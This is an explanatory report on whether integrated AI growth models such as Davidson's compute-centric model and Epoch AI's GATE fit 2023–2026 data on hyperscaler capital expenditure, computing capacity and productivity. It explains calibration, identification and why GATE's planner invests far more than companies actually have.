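# Do AI growth models fit the data? Investment, revenue and productivity, 2023–2026

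## What is an integrated AI growth model, and how can it be checked against data?

An integrated AI growth model is a system of equations in which spending on artificial intelligence, the range of work AI can do and the output of the economy determine one another. Economists and AI researchers build these models to estimate how much AI could add to growth, and how soon. Some produce explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%. Others produce gains so gradual that the early years look much like the years before them. Researchers can now check both kinds against several years of data on companies' AI spending, AI developers' revenue and productivity.

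### The feedback loop

The loop starts when companies spend money on AI capital expenditure (capex), which covers chips, servers, data centres and their power supply, and on researchers who design better chips and algorithms. All of this raises effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Software gains apply to every machine already running, while a better chip design helps only the machines that firms buy afterwards. Some of the spending replaces old hardware. In *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, the stock of hardware shrinks by about 30% a year unless firms renew it.

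More effective compute raises the automated share, the fraction of economically useful tasks that AI can perform. Developers use some of their compute to train AI systems, and larger training runs enable AI to perform harder tasks. They use the rest to run the trained systems, and the amount they use determines how much work AI does on each task, much as the number of workers would. Automation raises output because AI takes over some tasks and people move to the ones that remain. Higher output leaves more income to invest, and the prospect of profit from further automation gives companies a reason to invest it in AI.

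In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in an input. If 1% more compute makes AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability raises output by 0.4%, then 1% more compute raises output by 0.2%. If investment keeps pace with output, purchases of new compute also rise by 0.2%. The loop's strength is then 0.2, which is so far below 1 that growth in compute slows down unless something outside the loop sustains it. If the strength were above 1, growth would speed up on its own. When several loops run in parallel, their strengths add.

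There is little evidence on the actual values. Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the research loop, in which better AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, partly because they expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower. The research loop can sustain an acceleration only if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of what AI systems can do, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, is about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising. Extending the estimate to the economic loops would require five more elasticities, including the response of output to AI capability.

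"Output" in this loop can mean GDP or the revenue of a single AI company, and the choice matters for any test. A developer whose sales rise can buy more chips long before AI visibly affects national output, and Cunningham and colleagues think this smaller loop is clearly operating already. They also allow for AI that improves quickly at optimising algorithms but slowly at most other paid work, in which case research could accelerate without faster GDP growth.

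### Models in which investment is an assumption

Many models of AI and growth leave out the link from output back to investment. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the part of output growth that added labour and capital do not explain, by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, place that figure at the low end of a very wide range. Acemoglu's calculation starts from the tasks that AI will affect and the savings on them, and output does not influence the amount of AI. The climate study *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) instead takes AI investment for 2013 to 2024 from Stanford's AI Index. Such models can estimate the effects of a given amount of AI, but they do not explain why companies bought that amount.

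Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, is an early attempt at an integrated model. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require a ten-thousandfold increase in the effective compute of the largest training run, though anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold seemed plausible. The growth rate of effective compute was the sum of the growth rates of software efficiency, computation per dollar, and dollars spent.

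With human investment alone, the model took about 12 years to cover that distance. When partial automation fed back into software research, chip research and GDP, it took about 5 years. Davidson then reran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. The median run took 3 years, and 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years.

Davidson's model assumed a growth rate for investment instead of deriving it from expected profit. Governments and large companies would at some point "wake up" to what AI was worth, and worldwide spending on computation would from then on grow by about 22% a year. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson reached that rate by averaging three loose analogies: the growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Davidson called the numbers in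 that part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". GDP growth could raise spending further, which closed the feedback loop, but no company in the model compared the price of a chip with the income it would earn. If actual spending grows at a different rate, the guess was wrong, but this doesn't count against the rest of the theory. Davidson also left out delays between developing an AI system and putting it to use, and any comparison with GDP figures has to allow for them.

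Davidson guessed how much would be invested in AI, while later models derive the amount from a decision. In *GATE*, for instance, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make households as well off as possible over time. The model's equations then give an amount of AI investment that can be tested against spending data.

### From automated tasks to measured output

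A production function is the equation that turns inputs into output. A common version is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where Y is output, K is capital, L is hours of labour and A is overall efficiency. If capital grows by 10% and nothing else changes, output grows by 2.9%.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A firm that makes $5,000 of goods in 100 hours produces $50 an hour. Total factor productivity (TFP) corresponds to A. If output grows by 3% while capital grows by 4% and hours by 1%, the inputs account for 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%, and TFP has grown by the remaining 1.1%.

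An investment boom, such as the building of new data centres, can raise measured labour productivity without raising TFP. In the production function above, a 10% increase in capital with hours unchanged raised labour productivity by 2.9% and left TFP the same. Model results also need some translation before they can be compared with the statistics. *GATE* holds TFP constant and treats AI as additional labour, whereas national statisticians record the chips as capital.

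How much automation adds to output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. (It differs from the elasticities that link the steps of the loop.) If AI labour becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour and firms respond by using 5% more of it relative to human labour, the elasticity is 0.5. In an economy with two equally important tasks, where AI performs one at a level of 100 and people perform the other at a level of 1, combined output is about 30 if the elasticity is 2 but about 2 if it is 0.5. In the second case, output cannot exceed 2 however much AI is added, because the scarce input limits output when the elasticity is below 1. Economists call tasks that others cannot readily replace weak links, and these slow early growth in a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

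### Fitting a model and testing it

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that it reproduces selected facts or matches outside estimates. The facts used this way are called targeted facts. Only the remaining, untargeted facts can test the model.

Today's AI investment is often a targeted fact. *GATE* starts from $200 billion a year of spending on compute, which Epoch AI derived from the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms were spending in 2024. Because the 2024 figure is an input, the simulation would match it even if every other equation in the model were wrong, so the match is not evidence for the model. Investment in later years can test the model, because the equations generate those figures.

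Wachter and Wachter deliberately choose the size of a jump in AI productivity so that their model reproduces the rise in capex at five large American technology companies, including forecasts through 2027. This is a legitimate way to work out what would have to be true of AI for the spending to make sense, but it means that a close match with capex is not evidence for the model. Evidence has to come from what the model implies for GDP and for AI's share of the economy.

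Even a perfect fit can leave the parameters open. Identification is the question of whether the data single out one parameter value or are equally consistent with several. A toy model with two parameters shows the difficulty. Let f be the automated share and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below 1. Suppose that AI performs the automated tasks in unlimited quantity and that workers spread themselves evenly over the rest. Output is then higher than it would be without AI by the factor

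(1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ)).

When σ is close to 0, the outer exponent is close to 1, and the whole gain comes from having more people on each remaining task. Davidson used the same reasoning for a rough check in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where automating 20% of tasks puts 25% more workers on each of the others and so raises GDP by about 25%. With a higher σ, the abundance of automated work raises GDP further.

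Suppose now that economists observe a single number: AI has raised output by 2%.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Automated share that gives a 2% gain | Output relative to no AI once the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 16 times |

Every row fits the observation exactly, as do countless pairs of automated share and elasticity in between, but the forecasts in the last column differ by a factor of almost seven. Measuring the automated share independently would determine which pair is right. For example, a share of 1.0% fits the observation only if the elasticity is 0.5.

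Modellers rarely have that measurement, so they fix some parameters and solve for another. To set the starting automated share in *GATE*, Epoch AI holds the elasticity of substitution and other parameters at baseline values, then looks for the value at which the model's compute spending as a percentage of GDP matches the actual figure. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed elasticity, and Epoch AI acknowledges that there is very little empirical evidence on how well tasks substitute for one another.

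### What investment, revenue and productivity can reveal

Companies buy chips for the income they expect over the following years, so AI capex reflects those expectations. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, then calculate the productivity that would justify the spending. This inference holds only if the companies' expectations are sound, which can't be determined from the spending itself.

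AI developers' revenue measures what users pay for present use. Customers have judged that the service is worth at least its price, and many would have paid more, so revenue understates the benefit to them. Revenue also doesn't translate directly into the share of tasks automated, because the same sales can come from a few valuable tasks or from many cheap ones.

Productivity shows what the economy gains, including the gains that users keep. It is the series closest to the output in the models but the hardest to interpret, because AI is one of many influences on it and because building data centres counts as output. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes how researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis divide AI's contribution to GDP growth into information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data-centre construction. All four are categories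 of investment, and none measures the work AI has done for its users.

The accounting study *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) separates the effect of building data centres from the effect of using them. In the first three quarters of 2025, IT and AI-related capital spending raised US demand substantially but raised GDP by less, since much of the hardware was imported. Services from the new data centres could add a comparable amount over the following quarters, if prices and rates of use held. A model in which growth comes from automation should be tested against the output of those services and of the firms that buy them, because building the data centres would raise GDP even if the machines later stood idle.

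## How much has been invested in AI since 2023?

The national accounts do not report AI investment separately, so researchers usually start from the capital expenditure of five American companies: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together they spent about $150 billion in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, and they are on course to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on warehouses, and exclude spending by a growing number of other investors. Estimates of AI investment inside the United States are less than half as large.

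### Spending by company

Wachter and Wachter compiled the annual series below, in billions of dollars, mostly from company filings. Their forecasts date from June 2026. The October column gives the companies' newer guidance, which Fitzgerald (2026) collected in *Follow the CAPEX* after the third-quarter results.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October guidance) | 2027 (June estimate) |
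|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805, with Oracle at 65 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat between 2022 and 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The midpoint of the October guidance, about $795 billion, is 5% above the June forecast. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, so the cut doesn't indicate weaker demand.

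In the third quarter of 2026, the four largest companies spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their total for the first nine months passed $515 billion. To meet their guidance, they need to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the third-quarter pace. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, so a total including its leases could be higher.

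### Forecasts for 2027

Wachter and Wachter estimated spending of $1,090 billion in 2027, when no company had yet issued formal guidance for that year. They based the estimate on signed customer contracts, data-centre leases that had yet to begin, and recent rates of spending. In October, Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies will probably spend a trillion dollars, close to Wachter and Wachter's figure of $985 billion for the same four.

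The market researcher TrendForce counts nine companies: the same four plus Oracle and China's ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. That is growth of 60%, compared with 44% in Wachter and Wachter's estimates.

Contracts already signed make a large increase plausible, but financing could limit it. Alphabet's purchase commitments, payable over several years, rose from $332 billion in March 2026 to $924 billion at the end of September. According to a Chinese broker's note reported in 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026), the four companies' operating cash flow grew by 10.4% in the year to the third quarter, while their cash capex grew by 108%. Only Microsoft still covered its investment from its operations.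 Unless revenue grows faster, the companies will have to fund much of any further increase through borrowing or new shareholders.

### Two totals for the same quarter

*北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, puts the four companies' total third-quarter capex at $247 billion, which is almost certainly a misprint for $207 billion. The article gives $75.9 billion for Amazon, $45.2 billion for Microsoft and $51.4 billion for Google. Adding the $34.9 billion that Meta reported brings the total to about $207 billion.

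The remaining $3 billion difference between $207 billion and $210 billion comes from Amazon. Fitzgerald's figure for the company is higher because it includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit.

中财网's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026) gives a third total of $200.5 billion, up 108%, published two days before the same site's $247 billion figure. The broker's note gives the same growth rate for cash capex, so this total presumably excludes leases and counts only cash paid during the quarter. It is within $10 billion of Fitzgerald's total, but its growth rate is much higher, at 108% compared with 84%.

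Most of that difference comes from Microsoft's leasing a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, the four companies' capex was about $114 billion including leases and about $96 billion in cash. Microsoft accounted for some $15 billion of the gap, because it invested about $35 billion in total but paid only $19.4 billion in cash. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the faster growth of its cash spending to its smaller share of leases and to delays between receiving equipment and paying for it. A shift from leasing to buying therefore raises the growth rate in a cash-only series, even if the company installs no more machines.

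### Other reasons why counts differ

Some of the capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and Amazon also invests in warehouses, robots and satellites. The five companies were already spending $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, on ordinary cloud computing, logistics, offices and some early AI. Subtracting that $155 billion from each later year's total would give a rough estimate of spending on the AI boom. The AI spending already included in the 2022 figure would make this estimate too low, while any growth in the companies' other businesses since then would make it too high.

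Wachter and Wachter's series overstates growth from 2025 to 2026 because it mixes fiscal and calendar years for Microsoft and Oracle. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers July 2024 to June 2025 and Oracle's covers June 2024 to May 2025, but the 2026 forecasts for both companies approximate the calendar year, so their growth is measured over 18 months instead of 12. The quarterly data in the paper's appendix imply that Microsoft spent about $83 billion in calendar 2025, not $65 billion, and that Oracle spent about $34 billion in the year to November 2025, not $21 billion. These corrections raise the five-company total for 2025 to about $412 billion and lower the growth implied by the June forecast for 2026 from 98% to 83%.

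A five-company count also leaves out a good deal of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The missing American companies include Elon Musk's xAI, which spent $12.7 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and spent $21.5 billion. Wachter and Wachter put the combined spending of these two and three smaller firms at about $17 billion in 2024, $41 billion in 2025 and $95 billion in 2026. Oracle's capex also understates the amount of equipment in its data centres, because some customers pay for the chips or bring their own.

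CoreWeave's capex can be added to the total without counting the same chips twice, because when a larger company rents computing power from CoreWeave, it records an operating expense, and only CoreWeave records an investment. Adding AI developers' computing bills would cause double counting, because any rent in those bills pays for machines that already appear in another company's capex. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

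Rising prices are a further complication because they increase spending without adding computing power. In a July note, the Federal Reserve (2026) described the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips as "becoming a binding constraint as models scale". Meta raised its 2026 guidance by $10 billion in April, mainly because components had become more expensive. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also mentioned higher memory and storage costs when presenting the third-quarter results (陆, 2026). General inflation is a poor guide to the price of AI hardware, which depends on memory shortages and rapid improvements in chips. Wachter and Wachter nonetheless use it to justify treating their dollar figures as if prices were constant, arguing that general inflation of 8–12% between 2024 and 2027 is small compared with the growth in investment.

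### AI investment as a share of the US economy

Wachter and Wachter compare the five companies' capex with US GDP and with private fixed investment, which is all private spending on buildings, equipment, software and other long-lived assets.

| Year | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (June forecast) | 2.4% | 13.7% |
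| 2027 (June estimate) | 3.4% | 19.2% |

They put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP, which AI spending exceeds by a wide margin in 2026 on this count. But the AI percentages divide worldwide capex by US GDP, so they show how large the spending is, not what share of the US economy goes into AI.

Klein (2026), in *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom*, calculates that the five companies' capex in the first quarter of 2026, about $150 billion, equalled about 2% of US GDP. National statistics give a much lower figure. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts AI-related investment within the US at about 0.8% of GDP in the same quarter. Investment in all computing infrastructure, including ordinary business computers, was about 1.5% of GDP, roughly double its 2015–2022 average.

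Epoch AI isolates the AI part by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and attributing everything above it to AI. It then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. The method includes companies of every kind but excludes data centres abroad. Its weak point is the assumption that non-AI spending on computers stayed on trend. The estimate is too high if some of the extra spending went on ordinary office computers, and too low if firms cut back on those to pay for AI.

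By the third quarter, US spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings had reached 2.5% of GDP, against an average of 1.3% for 2009–2024, as Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports. This is almost the same as Wachter and Wachter's 2.4% for 2026, but only by coincidence, since Klein's category includes all the ordinary equipment that businesses were buying before the boom. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is the better guide to AI, and it is still below the telecoms peak of 1.5%. Within the United States, then, the AI boom had probably not overtaken the telecoms boom by late 2026, although it was getting close. (Because of imports, none of these shares measures the boost to GDP.)

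### Growth in computing capacity

Chip sales provide a check that doesn't depend on prices. Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold and converts them into a common unit, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

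These figures are for additions to capacity, which can grow at a different rate from total capacity. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and its more recent estimate for a single year is 2.6-fold. The estimates are compatible, because if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will gradually settle at the same rate.

Computing capacity has grown faster than spending. New installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, according to Epoch AI, while the five companies' capex rose 1.7-fold. Very roughly, a dollar of capex bought 60% more computing power than a year earlier, despite the cost of buildings and memory. The gain can be larger for particular uses. In a year when total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

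### Which figure should a model match?

A model of the world economy, such as Davidson's compute-centric model or *GATE*, should match worldwide spending on computing as a share of world GDP. TrendForce's $957 billion for 2026 is the nearest published total, though it includes Amazon's warehouses and omits xAI and CoreWeave. *GATE*'s starting value is based on the quarterly spending of major AI firms, so the most comparable recent figure is the $210 billion that the four largest companies spent in the third quarter of 2026. Any test of *GATE* over time also has to use one definition of investment throughout, because switching to a nine-company total partway through would make the added companies' spending look like growth.

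Models of US output or productivity need a measure of investment within the United States. Juniewicz's figure of 0.8% of GDP for early 2026 suits them better than the 2% figure based on worldwide capex, which includes data centres in other countries.

Worldwide capex does suit a model of companies' investment decisions, such as Wachter and Wachter's, because a company weighs its whole budget against its expected income from all countries. For such a model, the most important question is how much of the early spending was for AI. Total capex rises sevenfold, from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. If $100 billion went to other purposes in each of those years, AI investment would rise 18-fold, from $55 billion to $990 billion.

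A model in which computing power determines how many tasks AI can perform should separate computing equipment from buildings. Servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter, and the company expects them to last about six years, compared with seven to 40 years for data centres. *GATE*'s depreciation rate of 30% a year is plausible for chips but far too high for buildings. Epoch AI's series for physical capacity is a better target than spending for the model's computing power, because a rise in memory prices would increase spending without enabling AI to do more work.

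## Why does the GATE model call for far more investment than has occurred?

In the default simulation of Epoch AI's model *GATE*, a planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly 60 times what the five big American technology companies spent that year. It invests this much because AI in the model is certain to automate every task eventually, and the planner counts the whole world's gain as its return. In the model, the cost of expanding chip production also rises so steeply that even a moderate increase in chips takes trillions of dollars.

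### From spending to computing power

The planner can buy chips, pay for research into better chips, or pay for research into better software. Both kinds of research follow the same equation:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × E^(−φ) × R^λ

E is current efficiency, R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation reproduces the growth rate at the start of 2025. Efficiency means computations per dollar for hardware and how much each computation achieves for software. Because φ is positive, improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises.

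The exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so extra spending has little effect on efficiency growth. Spending ten times as much would raise the annual growth rate of hardware efficiency from 27.5% to 38%, and that of software efficiency from 70% to 97%. Epoch AI based the exponent on the history of the chess program Stockfish, then lowered it because some extra funding goes into higher prices for research. Progress also slows as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which is 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

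Chips cost more when the planner buys them quickly. Let x be the computing power bought in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. The model's cost equation then implies that the average chip costs

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

times its ordinary price. By default a is 2 years and the exponent χ is 4. Replacing the 30% of hardware that wears out each year (x = 0.3) costs 2.3 times the ordinary price. Buying as much computing power as already exists costs 10 times the ordinary price, and buying twice as much costs 39 times. These adjustment costs represent bottlenecks in chip factories and in the supply of specialised equipment.

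### From computing power to automated tasks

The planner puts all training compute into one continuous run, and the size of that run determines the automated share. A system can also handle somewhat harder tasks if it spends more computation on each one. At the default settings, this extra computation has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger.

The automated share of tasks stays at 10% until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises to 100% at 10^36.5 operations. A parameter called the compute gap sets the distance between the threshold and full automation. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is 10.8 powers of ten short of full automation. The default gap is 55% of that distance, or 5.9 powers of ten, so automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations. Each tenfold increase in compute after that automates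 another 15% of all tasks.

With extra thinking, a training run of about 10^28 operations is enough to reach that threshold. This is some 230 times the largest run of early 2025, but the model's stock of AI hardware can already perform 10^28 operations a year. The planner could therefore reach the threshold in about a year without buying more chips, by putting almost all of the hardware into a single run. Real developers could not, because the hardware belongs to competing companies and much of it is used to serve customers.

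The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin raise a related objection in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Rival laboratories train similar systems separately, so Benzell would divide the model's training compute by five. Under the default settings, cutting a training run to one-fifth of its size lowers the share of tasks it automates by about 11 percentage points, provided the smaller run is still past the threshold. This delays automation but doesn't prevent it, and Benzell suspects the delay might be only a year.

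Training is the main obstacle in the early years, because running the trained systems takes little compute at first. The number of AI workers on a task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Matching one person takes from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the low figure on early software for reading printed characters and the high one on estimates for the human brain. Once a capable enough system exists, less than a tenth of the starting hardware could do ten times as much work on the easiest 30% of tasks as people do now.

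### From automated tasks to output

People and AI workers are interchangeable on automated tasks, while only people can do the rest. The model combines the work done on all tasks into a labour composite:

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ is the substitution parameter. Its default value of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so scarce tasks hold back the total. Output then follows a Cobb–Douglas production function, the same type as the equation for Y in the first section:

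Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here K is capital other than AI hardware. Users can add a fixed input such as land, but the default leaves it out.

Suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour on 30% of tasks and that all workers move to the other 70%. Each remaining task then has 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many workers as before. Because ρ is negative, the term for a task done in unlimited quantity shrinks to zero, which leaves

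T = (0.7 × 1.43^(−0.65))^(−1/0.65) = 2.47.

Having more people on the remaining tasks raises the labour composite by a factor of 1.43, and the abundance of automated work raises it by a further factor of 1.73, for a combined factor of about 2.47. Output rises by 80% (2.47^0.65 = 1.80) before other capital adjusts. If firms later expanded their buildings and machinery in line with output, output would eventually rise by the full factor of 2.47.

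The result doesn't depend on AI labour being unlimited. Ten times the original amount of work on the automated tasks would still raise output by about 60% compared with an economy that has no automation. The model starts with 10% of tasks automated, however, and moving from 10% to 30%, with unlimited AI labour in both cases, raises output by about half.

Gains of this size explain why growth in the simulation takes off long before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating about 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, had expected bottlenecks to slow growth more.

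### What the planner is trying to achieve

The planner judges each year by the satisfaction that people get from consumption. If consumption per person is c, this satisfaction is

(c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η).

The planner adds up these amounts over all future years, discounting later ones by 5% a year and giving slightly more weight to larger populations. At the default η of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 37% as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Both the discounting and the falling value of extra consumption reduce the planner's incentive to give up consumption today for more later.

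In the GATE model, the potential gain from full automation outweighs the cost of investing far more. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. On that figure, reaching full automation six months sooner would be worth up to $25 trillion before discounting. A company would make the same calculation only if it expected to receive most of that money itself.

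No formula gives the planner's best choice, so a computer searches for it. It starts by guessing five decisions about how to divide output and compute for each of 160 years, then repeatedly adjusts them to increase total satisfaction. The search can go wrong, so small differences between runs deserve little weight. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls the method "clunky" and notes that the model has over forty parameters and that its optional extras can make simulations unstable. But Epoch AI also checks each solution against simpler plans, so a failed search is unlikely to explain a 60-fold gap.

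### Where the default values come from

| Parameter | Default | Range allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | 10^33 to 10^41 | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
| Compute gap | 55% | 40–80% | Judgement about what a decade of growth in compute could achieve |
| Substitution parameter (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Average of economy-wide estimates |
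| Adjustment-cost exponent (χ) | 4 | 3–5 | Assumption that chip production is harder to expand than other capital |
| Adjustment timescale (a) | 2 years | 1–4 years | Construction times of 635 chip factories |
| Starting compute investment | $200 billion | $50–800 billion | Spending by major AI firms in 2024 |
| Starting automated share | 10% | 5–20% | Share of world output spent on computing |

The training requirement comes from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Its highest plausible value is 100 million times the lowest. For the compute gap, Epoch AI reasoned that training compute would grow about 100,000-fold over a decade, to roughly 10^30.5 operations, and that AI might be automating substantially more work by then. Epoch AI describes the evidence for the compute gap as weak.

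The substitution parameter has a firmer source, a 2019 review that found elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87 for the economy as a whole. Epoch AI averaged the corresponding values of ρ (the exact average is −0.69). But the parameter represents how easily one task replaces another, which the reviewed studies did not measure. The adjustment-cost exponent is not based on any direct measurement. Economists often use an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, but Epoch AI chose 4 because chip manufacturing relies on equipment and materials that are hard to produce in greater quantities.

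According to Epoch AI, the results depend most on the training requirement, the compute gap and the returns to research. Fradkin lowered the gap from 55% to 40% in the online version of the model, so that automation starts later but then proceeds faster, and the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings that the website accepted, Benzell still got world growth of 10% a year by about 2030. The sliders can't be set to represent the view that AI might have little effect on growth for decades, so agreement among the permitted scenarios is weak evidence that a boom is likely.

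### A $25 trillion investment in the first year

The $25 trillion that the planner would invest in AI in 2025 is about 24% of world output. In Epoch AI's calibration, the world saves about 27% of its output, and almost all of that goes to replacing worn-out buildings and machinery. The planner could therefore invest this much in AI only by cutting consumption sharply or letting other capital run down.

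The $200 billion in the table is spending in 2024, before the simulation begins, so it does not prevent this leap. The planner starts with a given stock of chips, workforce and level of technology, but chooses investment freely from 2025 onwards. Adjustment costs depend on how fast the stock of chips grows, and the model adds no separate penalty for spending 125 times as much as the year before. Early investment in a simulation can therefore differ greatly from actual investment, as Epoch AI explains in the model's documentation.

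This explains how the mismatch arises, but the mismatch still matters. If the model described the world's opportunities correctly, and investors recognised them and could profit from them, actual spending would have jumped too.

Much of the $25 trillion would go on adjustment costs. The starting stock of 10^28 operations a year would cost only $10 billion at the model's ordinary price. With that stock, the cost equation implies that $25 trillion would buy about four times as much computing power as $200 billion, even if none went on research. The last chip bought with the $25 trillion would cost about 1,700 times the ordinary price. If the starting stock were ten times as large, which is closer to estimates of all the world's AI hardware, $25 trillion would still buy only five to six times as much as $200 billion.

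The gap is therefore much smaller in chips than in dollars. At the default settings, the planner's $25 trillion would multiply the stock of computing power about sixfold in a year. Companies have been roughly tripling the stock each year for less than 2% of that amount. Epoch AI's assumption about adjustment costs looks far too pessimistic by this comparison. But correcting it wouldn't necessarily reduce the planner's spending, because cheaper expansion would make it worthwhile to buy more chips.

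In GATE, the investment produces growth of 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider this "extremely unlikely", and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Benzell reasons that about a quarter of work could be done remotely, without new machinery. Even if AI able to do all of that work had appeared in early 2025, firms would have had to automate almost all of these jobs within two years to come close to such growth. Robots could not have spread through mining, cleaning and construction in that time.

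Epoch AI treats the simulations as conditional forecasts, which describe what would follow if the assumptions held, and considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. This is reasonable for a model with so many uncertain inputs, but it means that specific investment figures, such as the claim that the world should spend 60 times as much, are less reliable than the general patterns.

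### What happens when investors have less reason to invest

Potlogea and Ho tested three optional additions that might bring the model closer to reality. The first, a research wedge, accounts for the fact that a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. For example, rivals can copy an algorithm, and customers may gain much more than they pay. Setting the wedge at 10 barely changed the planner's initial investment.

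This is a weak test of whether uncaptured benefits explain the gap. According to the documentation, the wedge divides research spending by 10 before it enters the research equation. Because λ is only 0.14, this lowers the expected return on an extra dollar of research by 28%. (The 28% includes a division by the wedge that the published formula for this return omits.) The wedge doesn't change the return on chips. If a company received only a tenth of the benefits of its investments, its returns on both chips and research would fall by 90%.

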